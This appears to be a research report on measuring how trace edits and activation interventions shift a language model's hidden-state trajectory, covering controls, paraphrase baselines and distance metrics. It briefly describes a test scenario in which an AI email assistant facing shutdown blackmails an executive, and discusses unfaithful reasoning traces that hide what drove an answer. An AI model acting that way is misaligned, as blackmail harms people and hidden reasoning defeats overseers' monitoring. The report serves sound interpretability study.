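# Measuring how edits and interventions change a language model's hidden-state trajectory during reasoning

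## What a reasoning trajectory is and what an edit to it can reveal

Large language models answer many hard questions better when they first write out intermediate steps. Researchers call the text between the question and the answer a chain of thought, or a reasoning trace. This text may not be an accurate record of how the model reached its answer. The trace may help compute the answer, so that a different trace would have led to a different result, or the computation may run the same way whatever the model writes. Anyone who hopes to check a model's reasoning by reading its trace needs to know which is true.

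For each word of a trace, the model computes a large set of numbers, its internal activations. A hidden state is the vector (an ordered list of numbers) that the model computes at one place in the text after one stage of processing. The trajectory is the sequence of these vectors from the first word of the trace to the last. Several research groups now change the words of a trace, or the activations themselves, and measure how the trajectory changes.

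### How a model gets from one token to the next

A model handles text as tokens: words, pieces of words, numerals, punctuation marks. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe what happens to a token inside a decoder-only transformer, the design behind GPT and its relatives. The model first looks up a vector for the token, its embedding. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer changes it in two moves. An attention block collects information from the vectors at the same position and at all earlier positions. A feed-forward block then works on the vector at that position alone. Both blocks add their output to the vector and leave the old contents in the sum. Write $h_{t,\ell}$ for the hidden state at token position $t$ after layer $\ell$. Leaving aside a rescaling step, one layer computes

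$$m = h_{t,\ell-1} + \text{Attention}_\ell(h_{1,\ell-1}, \dots, h_{t,\ell-1})$$

$$h_{t,\ell} = m + \text{FeedForward}_\ell(m)$$

A hidden state is the token's embedding plus everything the layers so far have added to it, including information that attention has brought over from other tokens. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

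A reasoning trace produces too many hidden-state values to inspect by eye, so the field depends on summary measures. The LLaMA-type model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states holds 4,096 numbers. A trace of a hundred tokens in that model produces 3,200 hidden states, or about 13 million numbers. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so it produces three times as many hidden states per token.

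After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the final position by a matrix to get its logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities, and the system picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to these probabilities. It then appends that token to the text and repeats the procedure on the longer text.

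*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares this loop to a person working on a problem at a whiteboard. The person's memory resets every ten seconds, and between resets they can read the board and add one word. Anything they need after a reset must be on the board. Real systems also keep some earlier vectors in a key-value cache, but only to save computation. As Levy and colleagues point out, the model would otherwise recompute everything in the cache from the tokens.

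The loop also explains why a trace could matter. The number of layers limits how much computation the model can do in one pass. If a 32-layer model writes an intermediate result and then takes it back in as input, that result gets another 32 layers of processing.

### Two ways to draw the path

Suppose a model is solving this problem: A farmer's hens lay 15 eggs a day. She collects the eggs for 2 days, keeps 6 and sells the rest at 3 dollars each. How much money does she earn? The model writes a three-step trace.

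1. 15 × 2 = 30 eggs.
2. 30 − 6 = 24 eggs to sell.
3. 24 × 3 = 72 dollars.

It then answers 72. The hidden states behind the start of the first step form a grid, if each numeral counts as one token and the tokens of the question stay out of the picture:

| | "15" | "×" | "2" | "=" | "30" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| layer 32 | $h_{1,32}$ | $h_{2,32}$ | $h_{3,32}$ | $h_{4,32}$ | $h_{5,32}$ |
| layer 16 | $h_{1,16}$ | $h_{2,16}$ | $h_{3,16}$ | $h_{4,16}$ | $h_{5,16}$ |
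| layer 1 | $h_{1,1}$ | $h_{2,1}$ | $h_{3,1}$ | $h_{4,1}$ | $h_{5,1}$ |
| embedding | $h_{1,0}$ | $h_{2,0}$ | $h_{3,0}$ | $h_{4,0}$ | $h_{5,0}$ |

Each row, read from left to right, is a trajectory across tokens, and each column, read from bottom to top, is a trajectory across layers. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) call these horizontal and vertical trajectories in *Chaos in reason*. The column above "=" shows how the model predicts "30", because its top state, $h_{4,32}$, produces the logits for that prediction. The row shows how the states change as the written argument advances. In this report, "trajectory" by itself means a row.

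Studies that measure a row differ in which layer they use. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) and *Beyond Scalars* (2026) both use the final layer. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ye, Wong and colleagues, 2026) uses the middle layer, as a compromise between early layers that mostly process the token and late layers that serve the task at hand. Other work measures columns. According to *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026), Chain-of-Embedding adds up how far and at what angle the hidden state moves from layer to layer. Row and column results describe different things, even when both papers use the word "trajectory".

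*Beyond Scalars* writes the trajectory as $h_1 \to h_2 \to \dots \to h_T$, where the arrows mark the order of the tokens, not cause and effect. The word "trajectory" can therefore mislead, because it suggests a thrown ball, whose next position follows from its present position and speed. By the equations above, when the text is given, $h_{5,16}$ depends on the layer-15 states at all five positions but not on $h_{4,16}$. When the model writes the text itself, $h_{4,16}$ does influence $h_{5,16}$, but only through the next token. It affects the logits at position 4, the model chooses a token from those logits, and that token becomes the input at position 5.

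### One problem, two runs

The original run is the pass that produced the answer 72. Suppose we change the first step to "15 × 2 = 32" and run the model on the altered trace. Ye and colleagues used this same change, from 30 to 32, as one of their corruptions. The change to the words is a text edit, and the second pass is the edited run. If the model uses the false number and calculates correctly from there, it will get 26 eggs and 78 dollars.

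Tokens can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so every hidden state before the edited token is identical in both runs. At the edited token, the states differ from the embedding upwards simply because "32" and "30" are different tokens. The informative differences occur at later positions where both texts have the same token. There the two runs start from the same embedding, so any difference in higher layers must come from attention to earlier positions.

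An activation intervention changes a hidden state but not the text. The experimenter stops the model after layer 16 at the token "30", replaces the hidden state there, for instance with the state from the run that contained "32", and lets the computation continue. If the text is held fixed, the change can affect all later positions from layer 17 on, but at layer 16 it moves only one point. A researcher who measured the trajectory only at layer 16 would see that one displaced point and might conclude that the intervention had done nothing else, even if the states at later positions had changed at layer 17.

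Text edits and activation interventions also differ in how their effects last. After a text edit, the hidden states are those the new text produces, so a fresh pass over that text would reproduce them. After an activation intervention, the hidden states no longer match the text, and the effect lasts only through the cached vectors and any new words it causes the model to write. If the cache is cleared before the wording changes, recomputing it from the text restores the original run.

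There are many kinds of text edits and interventions, and each has its own controls. It also matters whether the experimenter keeps the later steps, deletes them or lets the model write new ones.

### The first tests looked only at answers

The first experiments of this kind did not examine hidden states. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 reasoning traces per question, most of them three to six sentences long. In one test, they cut each trace short after each sentence in turn and had the model answer immediately. In another, a second model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the first model continued from there to an answer.

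The results depended heavily on the task. On AQuA, a collection of algebra word problems, the model's final answer with the trace differed from its answer without one more than 60 per cent of the time. On three sets of elementary science questions, the answers differed less than 10 per cent of the time. Greater dependence on the trace did not always bring a greater gain in accuracy. LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil-service examination, showed the second-strongest dependence, but writing a trace raised accuracy there by only about a point, to 43 per cent. A smaller model, with 13 billion parameters, changed its answer after reasoning more often than the large one did on seven of the eight tasks. Lanham and colleagues suspected that the large model used the trace less because it could often manage without it.

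In the same year, Miles Turpin and colleagues edited the prompt instead of the trace. They added a cue, such as a remark that the suggested answer is (A), or worked examples in which the answer is always (A). They found cases in which the cue changed the answer but the trace did not mention it. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, classify such a trace as unfaithful, meaning that it misreports the process behind the answer.

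The two papers tested different things, though people often cite them together for the claim that models do not mean what they write. Truncating the trace or planting mistakes in it tests whether the trace is a cause of the answer, while planting a cue tests whether the trace omits a cause. In an example from Parcalabescu and Frank, a model has to work out 3! (three factorial, which is 6), receives the hint that the answer is 3, and writes "3! = 3" before it answers 3. The trace doesn't mention the hint, but it may still have helped cause the answer if the hint changed the written step and that step then determined the answer.

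### What an answer leaves open

Suppose the model in the egg example still answers 72 after the trace is edited to contain 32. Three different processes could produce that answer. The model may have computed 72 from the question and ignored the trace. It may have processed the false step, recognized that 15 × 2 is 30, and corrected the sum. Or the edit may have made 72 less likely and 78 more likely, but not by enough to make 78 the top answer.

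A changed answer is hardly easier to interpret. If the model says 78, it may have carried the 32 through the remaining steps, or it may equally have copied the number from the end of the trace. Lanham and colleagues note that models almost always state their result there before being asked for it. In one of their examples, the planted mistake leads to 6 per cent, which is not among the answer choices, and the continued trace then settles on 4.67 per cent, one of the choices. The edit clearly had an effect, but the final letter is not enough to determine how much of the answer came from arithmetic and how much from the list of choices.

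Because of difficulties like these, Parcalabescu and Frank argued that tests that alter the input and compare outputs measure a model's self-consistency, which is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. They also objected to the planted-mistake test, because a model that can solve the problem without its trace may ignore a mistake in the trace by being faithful to the question. Lanham and colleagues had already acknowledged that they had no separate way to learn what the model's internal reasoning was, so they could not compare the trace with it.

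Hidden states offer an imperfect comparison for a model's written reasoning. They can show when the final answer becomes readable from the model's activations. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict the final answer from the activations of two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On easy recall questions, the classifiers could identify the answer long before a monitor that read only the text could, and the models kept writing anyway. The pattern was different on hard science questions that needed several inferences, where Boppana and colleagues describe the reasoning as genuine. The answer line looks the same in both cases. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) observes that most tests of faithfulness judge a model or a whole response, whereas a trajectory has a point for every token and so can show the step at which two runs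 diverge.

In the egg example, this would help distinguish the ways the model could still have reached 72. If it ignored the trace, a classifier should find 72 in its states before the edited step, and the later states should stay close to those of the original run. If it corrected the error, the states should move away after the "32" and then come back. These are expectations about an idealised case, and neither pattern would be conclusive alone. A state can contain information that the model never uses. Ferrando and colleagues also note that when an experimenter disturbs one component, later components sometimes compensate, so a component that normally matters can appear not to. Researchers also disagree about what the trace is for. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) separates the written words, the hidden-state trajectory and the amount of computation as competing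 explanations of why reasoning helps.

Ye and colleagues reason that if the written reasoning drives the computation, corrupting it should disrupt both the answer and the internal representations; if it doesn't, the internal computation may continue unchanged. This is a useful guide to what to measure, but a transformer's internal states can hardly stay exactly the same after an edit. Attention passes information from each token to later ones, so almost any change of wording, even replacing "eggs to sell" with "eggs for sale", will shift the later states somewhat. The distance between an original and an edited run therefore means little until someone has measured how far a harmless rewording shifts the same model's states on the same problem.

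## Choosing the edit and the controls

A control edit, such as a harmless rewording, changes about as much of the text or activations as the edit under test, but should not change the reasoning. Which control is fair depends on the kind of edit and on what the experimenter does with the rest of the trace.

### Changing the words of a step

The simplest text edit introduces one error into one step. Besides the egg sum, Ye and colleagues changed a running count of open brackets from 2 to 1, and changed a rule about invented creatures from "Every wumpus is a zumpus" to "No wumpus is a zumpus". The effect of an edit depends on which part of the step becomes false. Changing "15 × 2 = 30" to "15 × 2 = 32" passes a wrong value to the next step, whereas changing it to "15 × 7 = 30" leaves the result correct, so a model can continue from the 30 as it would have without the edit.

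Differences of this sort may explain a large disagreement between two experiments on GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school word problems. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) corrupted one step of a trace, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. Gemma-2-9B still reached the right answer about 96 per cent of the time. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted an error in the first 100 tokens of a solution, and the larger Gemma 2 27B recovered in only 12 to 16 per cent of cases. Jia and Mu changed a number or an operator, while Silver and colleagues had a much bigger model choose the error, which could also be a changed phrase ("60% of" became "60% more than"). The experiments also differ in other ways, such as where the error appears, so the wording of the edit is only one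 possible explanation. Readers need to see the planted errors to interpret a recovery rate.

Jia and Mu's results on multistep arithmetic, a task in the BIG-Bench Hard collection, suggest that the kind of edit matters. Numerical edits led to a wrong final answer in 64.5 per cent of continuations, compared with at most 24 per cent for verbal edits, such as a confident assertion of a wrong answer. Jia and Mu concluded, however, that the kind of edit hardly matters. They compared seven kinds, and in their statistical model the difficulty of the task accounted for 98.8 per cent of the explained variation and the kind of edit for 0.8 per cent.

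Deleting a step removes its content without adding a falsehood, but it also moves every later token closer to the start of the text, which by itself alters the hidden states slightly. And if the model writes the rest, it may write the deleted content again. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) measured how persistently deleted content returns. They regenerated the trace from the deleted sentence onwards, looked for a sentence with a similar meaning, regenerated again from there, and counted the rounds until the content no longer returned. Their main test case was a scenario in which an AI email assistant learns that it is about to be shut down and finds compromising material about the executive responsible. Sentences about the assistant's survival disappeared after roughly one to four rounds, the fewest of any category.

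Another option is to leave a sentence in the text but block attention to it. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) did this for all later tokens, in every layer, and measured how the model's predictions for each later sentence changed. The later tokens keep their positions under this method. The results agreed only modestly with those from regenerating the text, with an average rank correlation over 20 traces of 0.20, and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected because regeneration also captures a sentence's indirect effects through the sentences that follow from it.

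### Text from the model or from the experimenter

Macar and colleagues call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the new text itself at that point, and off-policy if it would not have. To make an on-policy edit, they have the model write many sentences from the same preceding text and keep those that express the meaning they want, such as doubt. Off-policy edits use sentences from the experimenter, another model or another context.

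In the blackmail scenario, off-policy sentences of doubt or ethical concern barely changed the rate of blackmail, while some on-policy sentences cut it by as much as 100 per cent. The pattern held when Macar and colleagues chose the positions at random instead of using the most influential ones. On competition mathematics, however, handwritten insertions had local effects more often than on-policy ones. The model carried on as before after only 9 per cent of handwritten insertions, compared with 32 per cent of on-policy ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context.

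The blackmail result also has a rival explanation, which is that the on-policy sentences may have worked better because they were more specific, whoever wrote them. "However, that's speculative", one of the on-policy sentences, is an objection to a particular plan, while the off-policy "But I'm not sure" would fit almost anywhere. Inserted text can still have an effect. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) tested four open models with 27,568 continuations and found that inserted statements of uncertainty measurably turned the models away from erroneous paths.

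Silver and colleagues use "on-policy" in a weaker sense, since the model under test wrote the opening of the solution but another model wrote the error. QwQ 32B, a model trained to reason at length, recovered from 66 per cent of errors on GSM8K after its own opening and from 24 per cent after another model's. DeepSeek's R1 recovered from nearly 90 per cent in both cases. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), every model begins its trace with the same prepared error, such as 3 + 4 = 6, which none of them wrote. This makes the models easy to compare.

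### Where a change can appear

In a fixed-text run, the model reads a trace that the experimenter supplies and generates no text. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so an edit should not change the hidden states before it. Comparing those states with the ones from the unedited run therefore checks the software. A difference larger than rounding error means the token positions are misaligned or something else has gone wrong.

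The unchanged part also distorts averages. Suppose a trace has $T$ tokens, the edit falls on token $k$, and the states from there on move by an average distance $\bar d$. The average over the whole trace is then

$$\frac{T - k + 1}{T}\,\bar d$$

In a 100-token trace where the mean change from the edited token onward is $\bar d = 1$, averaging over all tokens gives 0.81 for an edit at token 20 and 0.21 for an edit at token 80. A researcher who compared these numbers would conclude that early steps matter four times as much as late ones, although both edits had the same average effect on the tokens they could change. The average should start at the token after the edit and cover the same number of positions for every edit.

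### Keeping, regenerating or deleting the later steps

Suppose the experimenter changes the first step of the egg problem to "15 × 2 = 32" and leaves the later steps, "30 − 6 = 24" and "24 × 3 = 72", unchanged. Every later token then matches the original run, which makes this the cleanest design for comparing hidden states. It is a poor design for judging how the edit affects the answer, because the trace now contradicts itself and its last line still contains the original answer, 72. Rewriting the later steps to agree with the 32 would remove the contradiction, but the later tokens would then differ from the original run.

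In free-running generation, the model writes the continuation itself after the edit. It can carry the error forward or correct it, so the edit can have its full effect. But the edited and unedited runs soon contain different words. If the sixtieth token is "eggs" in one run and "dollars" in the other, their hidden states will differ whether or not the reasoning does. When the system samples tokens at random, even two continuations of the same text will diverge, so the baseline should be a set of continuations from the unedited text. For each sentence, Bogdan and colleagues generated 100 continuations from text that included it and 100 from text that stopped just before it.

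A person or another model also has to interpret free-running text. In Jia and Mu's study, only wrong final answers were easy to identify. When the final answer was correct, Jia and Mu used a second language model to decide whether the first had ignored the error or corrected it. Across four wordings of the instructions, the share classed as "ignored" ranged from 4 to 89 per cent. Two human annotators, working independently, agreed on 97 per cent of cases, which suggests that the distinction is real but that the automatic labels need checking.

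Many experiments corrupt one step and delete everything after it, as Ye and colleagues did in their study of three models. The edited trace then contains a falsehood and also lacks the remaining steps, so either change could affect the answer. A model that must answer straight after "15 × 2 = 32" may fail because of the 32, or because the trace never subtracts the 6 eggs and never multiplies by 3. A small effect is also ambiguous because, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge, the model may have relied little on the corrupted step, or the steps before it may already have been enough.

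An extra control cuts the trace at the same place but keeps the correct 30. Comparing it with the corrupted, shortened trace isolates the effect of the false number, and comparing it with the full original isolates the effect of losing the later steps. Replacing the step but keeping the rest tests whether the false number still matters when the model can read the later steps. Replacing the step and regenerating the rest tests whether the model carries the error forward.

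Forcing an immediate answer instead of letting the model continue can reverse a conclusion about which steps matter. Bogdan and colleagues interrupted a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model after each sentence and made it answer immediately. Sentences that carried out calculations had the largest effect on these answers. When they let the model continue instead, sentences that made plans or expressed uncertainty had the largest effect. A calculation can greatly change an immediate answer even if the model would have written that calculation anyway after choosing its plan.

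### A paraphrase has an effect of its own

The obvious control for a corrupted step is a paraphrase of that step, which changes the words and keeps the meaning. Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, found that such edits can have effects far from zero. They took 677 problems from GSM8K and either swapped the characters' names or rewrote the numbers in another format, such as "60 percent" for "60%". Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered both versions. A flip was a problem that a model solved in the original wording and failed in the new one.

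| Model | All changes | Names | Number formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 45.1% | 27.3% | 63.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.5% | 23.5% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 18.2% | 39.6% |

The models always chose the most probable token, so random sampling cannot explain the flips. Han and colleagues did not count problems that went from wrong to right, so the percentages do not measure how far overall accuracy fell. They also changed the question rather than the trace. A reworded step in the middle of a trace might do less harm, because the model can still read the original question, but that is an untested guess.

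The internal effect of a rewording varies from problem to problem. Han and colleagues applied the model's output matrix to the hidden state after each layer to get a provisional prediction, then measured how much these predictions differed between the two wordings. In Mistral-7B, the difference was about 1.7 times as large for problems whose answer flipped as for those whose answer stayed the same at layer 4, and 9.9 times as large at the last layer. A single paraphrase per problem is therefore a weak baseline. Several are better, and a study should report the spread of their effects and how often they changed the answer.

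A fair paraphrase should also match the corrupted step in length and in how much it surprises the model. The usual measure of surprise is perplexity. For a text of $n$ tokens it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

so a text whose every token had a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. Ye and colleagues rejected any corruption that changed the length by more than two tokens. They also rejected it if its perplexity was more than 1.5 times that of the original in arithmetic, or 3.5 times in the bracket and logic tasks. They did not apply these limits to their paraphrases, on the grounds that a paraphrase changes only the surface. For a comparison of hidden states that is a weakness, since a paraphrase that is longer or odder than the corruption may move the states further for reasons unrelated to meaning. Even a difference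 of two tokens means that the later words must be matched up again before anyone compares their states.

Regenerated text is a good source of paraphrases. When Bogdan and colleagues had the model replace a sentence, some replacements meant much the same as the original, and the researchers filtered these out to isolate the effect of a change in meaning. A study of trajectories could keep them as controls. Because the model generated them at the same point in the text, their perplexity should be close to that of its ordinary text.

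### Changing the activations

Activation interventions on a hidden state $h$ take three basic forms:

$$\text{noise: } h' = h + \varepsilon \qquad \text{replacement: } h' = h_{\text{other}} \qquad \text{steering: } h' = h + \alpha v$$

Noise adds a random vector $\varepsilon$ to the state to test whether its exact contents matter. Replacement, also called activation patching, swaps in a state from another run to test whether the model then gives that run's answer. Steering adds a chosen direction $v$, such as the average difference between states in correct and incorrect traces, scaled by a strength $\alpha$.

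All three move the state, and a large enough move in any direction can disturb the model. The standard control is a random vector of equal length, added at the same layer and position. That length is $\alpha\lVert v\rVert$ for steering with positive $\alpha$, and $\lVert h_{\text{other}} - h\rVert$ for replacement. In a model with 4,096 numbers per state, a random vector is almost perpendicular to any given direction, with a typical cosine of about 1/64, so it has almost no component along the direction being tested. A study should draw many random vectors, because a single one may be unusually harmless or harmful.

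Real hidden states occupy only part of the available space. A random vector may move the state outside that part even if it has the same length as the edit, while a replacement from another run stays inside. A state from an unrelated problem is therefore a useful second control, because the model really produces it.

Replacing only part of a hidden state with values from another natural state can still produce an unnatural one. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* with a disc of radius $r$ that contains all natural states. Combining the first coordinate of a natural state at $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of another at $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, about 41 per cent farther than the disc's edge. In real models, three common intervention methods also produced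 states that differed from natural states more than natural states differ from one another.

According to Grant and colleagues, some departures from natural states are harmless because they do not affect the later layers. Others activate pathways that the model does not normally use, and these may produce the behaviour the experimenter predicted. Experimenters cannot distinguish the two kinds from a change in the answer, so a study should report how far its altered states lie from natural ones.

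*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) includes such a check for Gemma 3. After steering, replacement or noise, the new state was 0.91 to 1.10 times as long as the old one. Across 3,000 trials, natural states at the same position mostly varied between 0.90 and 1.11. The same interventions at the next token moved the states about as far from normal but had a markedly different effect on the model's stated confidence, so displacement alone cannot account for the result. The check on direction is less convincing, because almost all states point in nearly the same direction and the test will not catch many unnatural ones. The cosine between altered and unaltered states stayed above 0.99, but 95 per cent of natural pairs were already above 0.997.

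The number of altered positions also needs a control. Disturbing forty tokens will usually do more damage than disturbing four, so an intervention on a trace needs to be compared with one on the same number of positions outside it. Those positions are hard to choose fairly, because the numbers in the question are essential to the problem. Disturbing any part of the question can also affect the whole trace, whereas a disturbance near the end of the trace can affect only the last few tokens. Instructions that are irrelevant to the solution are a safer choice than the problem itself.

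### Models can detect noise

Random noise may not be a neutral disturbance, even though it has no meaning, because language models can detect it in their activations. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) showed a model two sentences, disturbed its activations at one of them and asked which sentence had been disturbed. The disturbance was either Gaussian noise or dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero and scales up the rest. All eight models, which had 8 to 36 billion parameters, were about 80 per cent accurate or better once the disturbance was strong enough, and most reached 100 per cent.

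The disturbance might have drawn the models towards the affected sentence whatever the question. To test this, Fornasiere and colleagues asked easy questions, such as which of two sentences was about animals. Within a certain range of disturbance strengths, the models still answered more than 95 per cent of these correctly, even though the disturbed sentence was the wrong choice about half the time. For most models, Fornasiere and colleagues also ruled out the explanation that the disturbed sentence just seemed less probable as text.

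This makes noise a less neutral control than it looks. When noise in a trace changes the answer, the model may have lost information it needed, or it may have responded to the disturbance itself, for example by giving the affected passage less weight. The experiment does not show that models respond to the disturbance in this way when they reason. Fornasiere and colleagues asked models about the disturbance directly, and they applied it to every token of a sentence, in most tests at every layer. But the disturbance does leave a signal that models can use, and other interventions that produce unnatural states may well leave one too.

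The noise strength has to suit the model. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 was too weak for Qwen3-32B to locate, but the highest level at which Llama-3.1-8B still answered the easy questions reliably was 0.01. A study that used 0.05 for both would compare an intervention that did almost nothing with one that left the model unable to answer even easy questions reliably. Asking easy questions at the same strength as the main experiment is a quick way to check for this damage.

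### Matching the control to the edit

| Edit | What it tests | Main confound | Matching control |
|---|---|---|---|
| False number or negated rule | Whether later processing uses the content of the step | The new text is odd or has a different length | Paraphrases with similar token count and perplexity |
| Paraphrase | How far rewording alone moves the states | The rewording may itself change the answer | Several paraphrases per problem, with their flip rate |
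| Deletion of a step | Whether the model needs the step | Later tokens change position; the content may return | Neutral text of equal length; a check for returning content |
| Corruption followed by truncation | Whether the model can still answer from what is left | The falsehood and the missing steps act together | The correct trace, cut at the same place |
| Sentence regenerated by the model | What a plausible alternative would have led to | The new sentence may mean the same, or differ in several ways | Regenerated sentences that keep the meaning |
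| Sentence inserted by the experimenter | Whether outside text can redirect the reasoning | The sentence fits its context badly | A neutral sentence at the same place |
| Blocked attention to a sentence | Whether later tokens draw on it directly | The model never normally runs this way | The same block on another sentence of equal length |
| Noise | Whether the exact contents of the states matter | General disruption, which the model may detect | The same noise at equally many positions outside the trace; easy questions |
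| Replacement of states | Whether the states carry information from another run | Mixed states may be unnatural | States from an unrelated problem; random changes of equal length |
| Steering | Whether a particular direction affects the reasoning | Any push of that size might do the same | Many random vectors of equal length |

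## Measuring how far the edited run moves from the original

The simplest way to compare two runs is to take their hidden states at matching positions and measure the distance between them. Write $h_t$ for the original run's state at token position $t$ after a chosen layer, and $h'_t$ for the edited run's state at the same place. Most studies use one of two distances:

$$d_{\text{Euc}} = \lVert h'_t - h_t \rVert \qquad\qquad d_{\cos} = 1 - \frac{h_t \cdot h'_t}{\lVert h_t \rVert \, \lVert h'_t \rVert}$$

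Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between the two states. Cosine distance depends only on the angle between them. It is 0 when the states point the same way, 1 when they are perpendicular and 2 when they point in opposite directions.

An example with two-dimensional states shows that the two can disagree. Suppose the original run has three states and the edited run has four.

| Position | Original | Edited | Euclidean distance | Cosine distance |
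|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| 2 | (2, 0) | (3, 1) | 1.41 | 0.05 |
| 3 | (3, 0) | (2, 1) | 1.41 | 0.11 |
| 4 | none | (3, 1) | | |

From position 1 to position 2, the Euclidean distance rises while the cosine distance falls by four-fifths. The states at position 2 lie farther from the origin, so a wider gap between them spans a smaller angle. An identity connects the two measures:

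$$\lVert h' - h \rVert^2 = (\lVert h' \rVert - \lVert h \rVert)^2 + 2\,\lVert h \rVert\,\lVert h' \rVert\, d_{\cos}$$

The first term on the right comes from the difference in length and the second from the difference in direction. Direction accounts for 83 per cent of the squared distance at position 1 but only about a third at position 2.

### Runs of unequal length

Position 4 in the example has no counterpart in the other run. This happens whenever the model writes its own continuation and one run is longer than the other. Jaca and colleagues use three measures that work on runs of different lengths.

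Dynamic time warping pairs up the states of the two runs and adds the distances within the pairs. A state may have several partners, but the pairing may never go backwards in either run. The measure is the smallest total that any such pairing can achieve. If $C_{i,j}$ is the distance between state $i$ of one run and state $j$ of the other, a program can find this total by filling in a table cell by cell:

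$$S_{i,j} = \min(S_{i-1,j-1},\; S_{i-1,j},\; S_{i,j-1}) + C_{i,j}$$

Here $S_{i,j}$ is the smallest total for the two runs up to states $i$ and $j$.

For the example, the distances $C_{i,j}$ are:

| | (1, 1) | (3, 1) | (2, 1) | (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.00 | 2.24 | 1.41 | 2.24 |
| (2, 0) | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| (3, 0) | 2.24 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.00 |

The best route from the top left to the bottom right pairs (1, 0) with the first edited state, (2, 0) with the second and third, and (3, 0) with the fourth. The total is 1.00 + 1.41 + 1.00 + 1.00 = 4.41.

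Discrete Fréchet distance allows the same pairings but scores each one by its widest gap, then takes the lowest score, which here is 1.41. A lower score would require pairing the second edited state with (3, 0) and the third with (2, 0), each 1.00 away, but using both pairs would mean going backwards along the original run.

Hausdorff distance ignores order altogether. For every state in either run, it takes the distance to the nearest state in the other run, and then reports the largest of these:

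$$d_H = \max\Big(\max_i \min_j C_{i,j},\; \max_j \min_i C_{i,j}\Big)$$

In the example, every state lies directly above or below a state of the other run, so the Hausdorff distance is 1.00. The edited run jumped ahead, fell back and went forward again, but this does not affect the distance.

Dynamic time warping is a sum, so longer runs get larger values. Dividing by the number of pairs, which gives 1.10 here, removes most of this effect. Fréchet and Hausdorff distance each depend on a single gap, so one unusual token can decide the result. When two runs have the same length, time warping considers position-by-position pairing among its options, so it cannot raise the total above what that pairing gives. Warping can also hide a delay that the researcher wanted to measure, and control runs must be compared the same way. In a fixed-text run where the edit leaves the number of tokens unchanged,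 matching by position is better.

A more serious difficulty is that any pairing of freely written texts matches up different words. Jaca and colleagues found that distances between single hidden states were noisy and poorly related to differences in meaning, because a state mostly reflects its own token, so they compared windows of 16 consecutive tokens. Using windows reduces the noise but makes the timing less precise, since a single displaced state affects every window that contains it. The choice of measure also affects the apparent timing. For one pair of runs, some measures rose abruptly at the first differing token and others rose gradually, so a gradual curve alone is weak evidence that the runs drifted apart gradually.

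### Distances need a scale

A Euclidean distance of 100 is twice the length of a hidden state with norm 50, but only 2% of the length of one with norm 5,000. The natural correction is to divide by the norm of the original state, which gives the relative distance $\lVert h' - h \rVert / \lVert h \rVert$.

In *Hard or Just Unreached?*, Zhou, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether maths and science problems that a model fails in six sampled attempts are really beyond it. For each failed problem, they ran the model six more times without random sampling. In five of these runs, they replaced one hidden state, at the last token of the question, with an artificial vector. Depending on the model and the test, 10 to 29 per cent of the failed problems were solved in at least one of the six runs.

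To see what the replacement did inside the network, they examined Qwen-2.5-3B on 100 grade-school problems. They replaced the state after layer 26 with either a random vector of the same length or a vector of zeros, then followed the trajectory across layers at that position up to layer 35, the last. They reported the distances and lengths below, and dividing the distances by the lengths gives the relative distances.

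| | Layer 26 | Layer 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the normal state | 86.2 | 309.2 |
| Distance after random replacement | 121.8 | 466.7 |
| Relative distance | 1.41 | 1.51 |
| Distance after zero replacement | 86.2 | 415.1 |
| Relative distance | 1.00 | 1.34 |

After the random replacement, the Euclidean distance nearly quadruples, but the normal state becomes 3.6 times as long over the same layers, so the relative distance hardly changes. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the later layers carry the disturbance forward without correcting it. The relative distances support that conclusion, but they are not evidence that the layers amplify a random replacement much.

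The starting value is 1.41 because a random vector is almost perpendicular to the state it replaces, and two perpendicular vectors of equal length are $\sqrt{2}$ times that length apart. The average cosine between the two runs was 0.001 at layers 26 and 35, although it rose to 0.205 at layer 34. The identity above implies that the altered state was roughly 350 long at the last layer, compared with 309 for the normal one, so almost all of the squared distance still came from the difference in direction.

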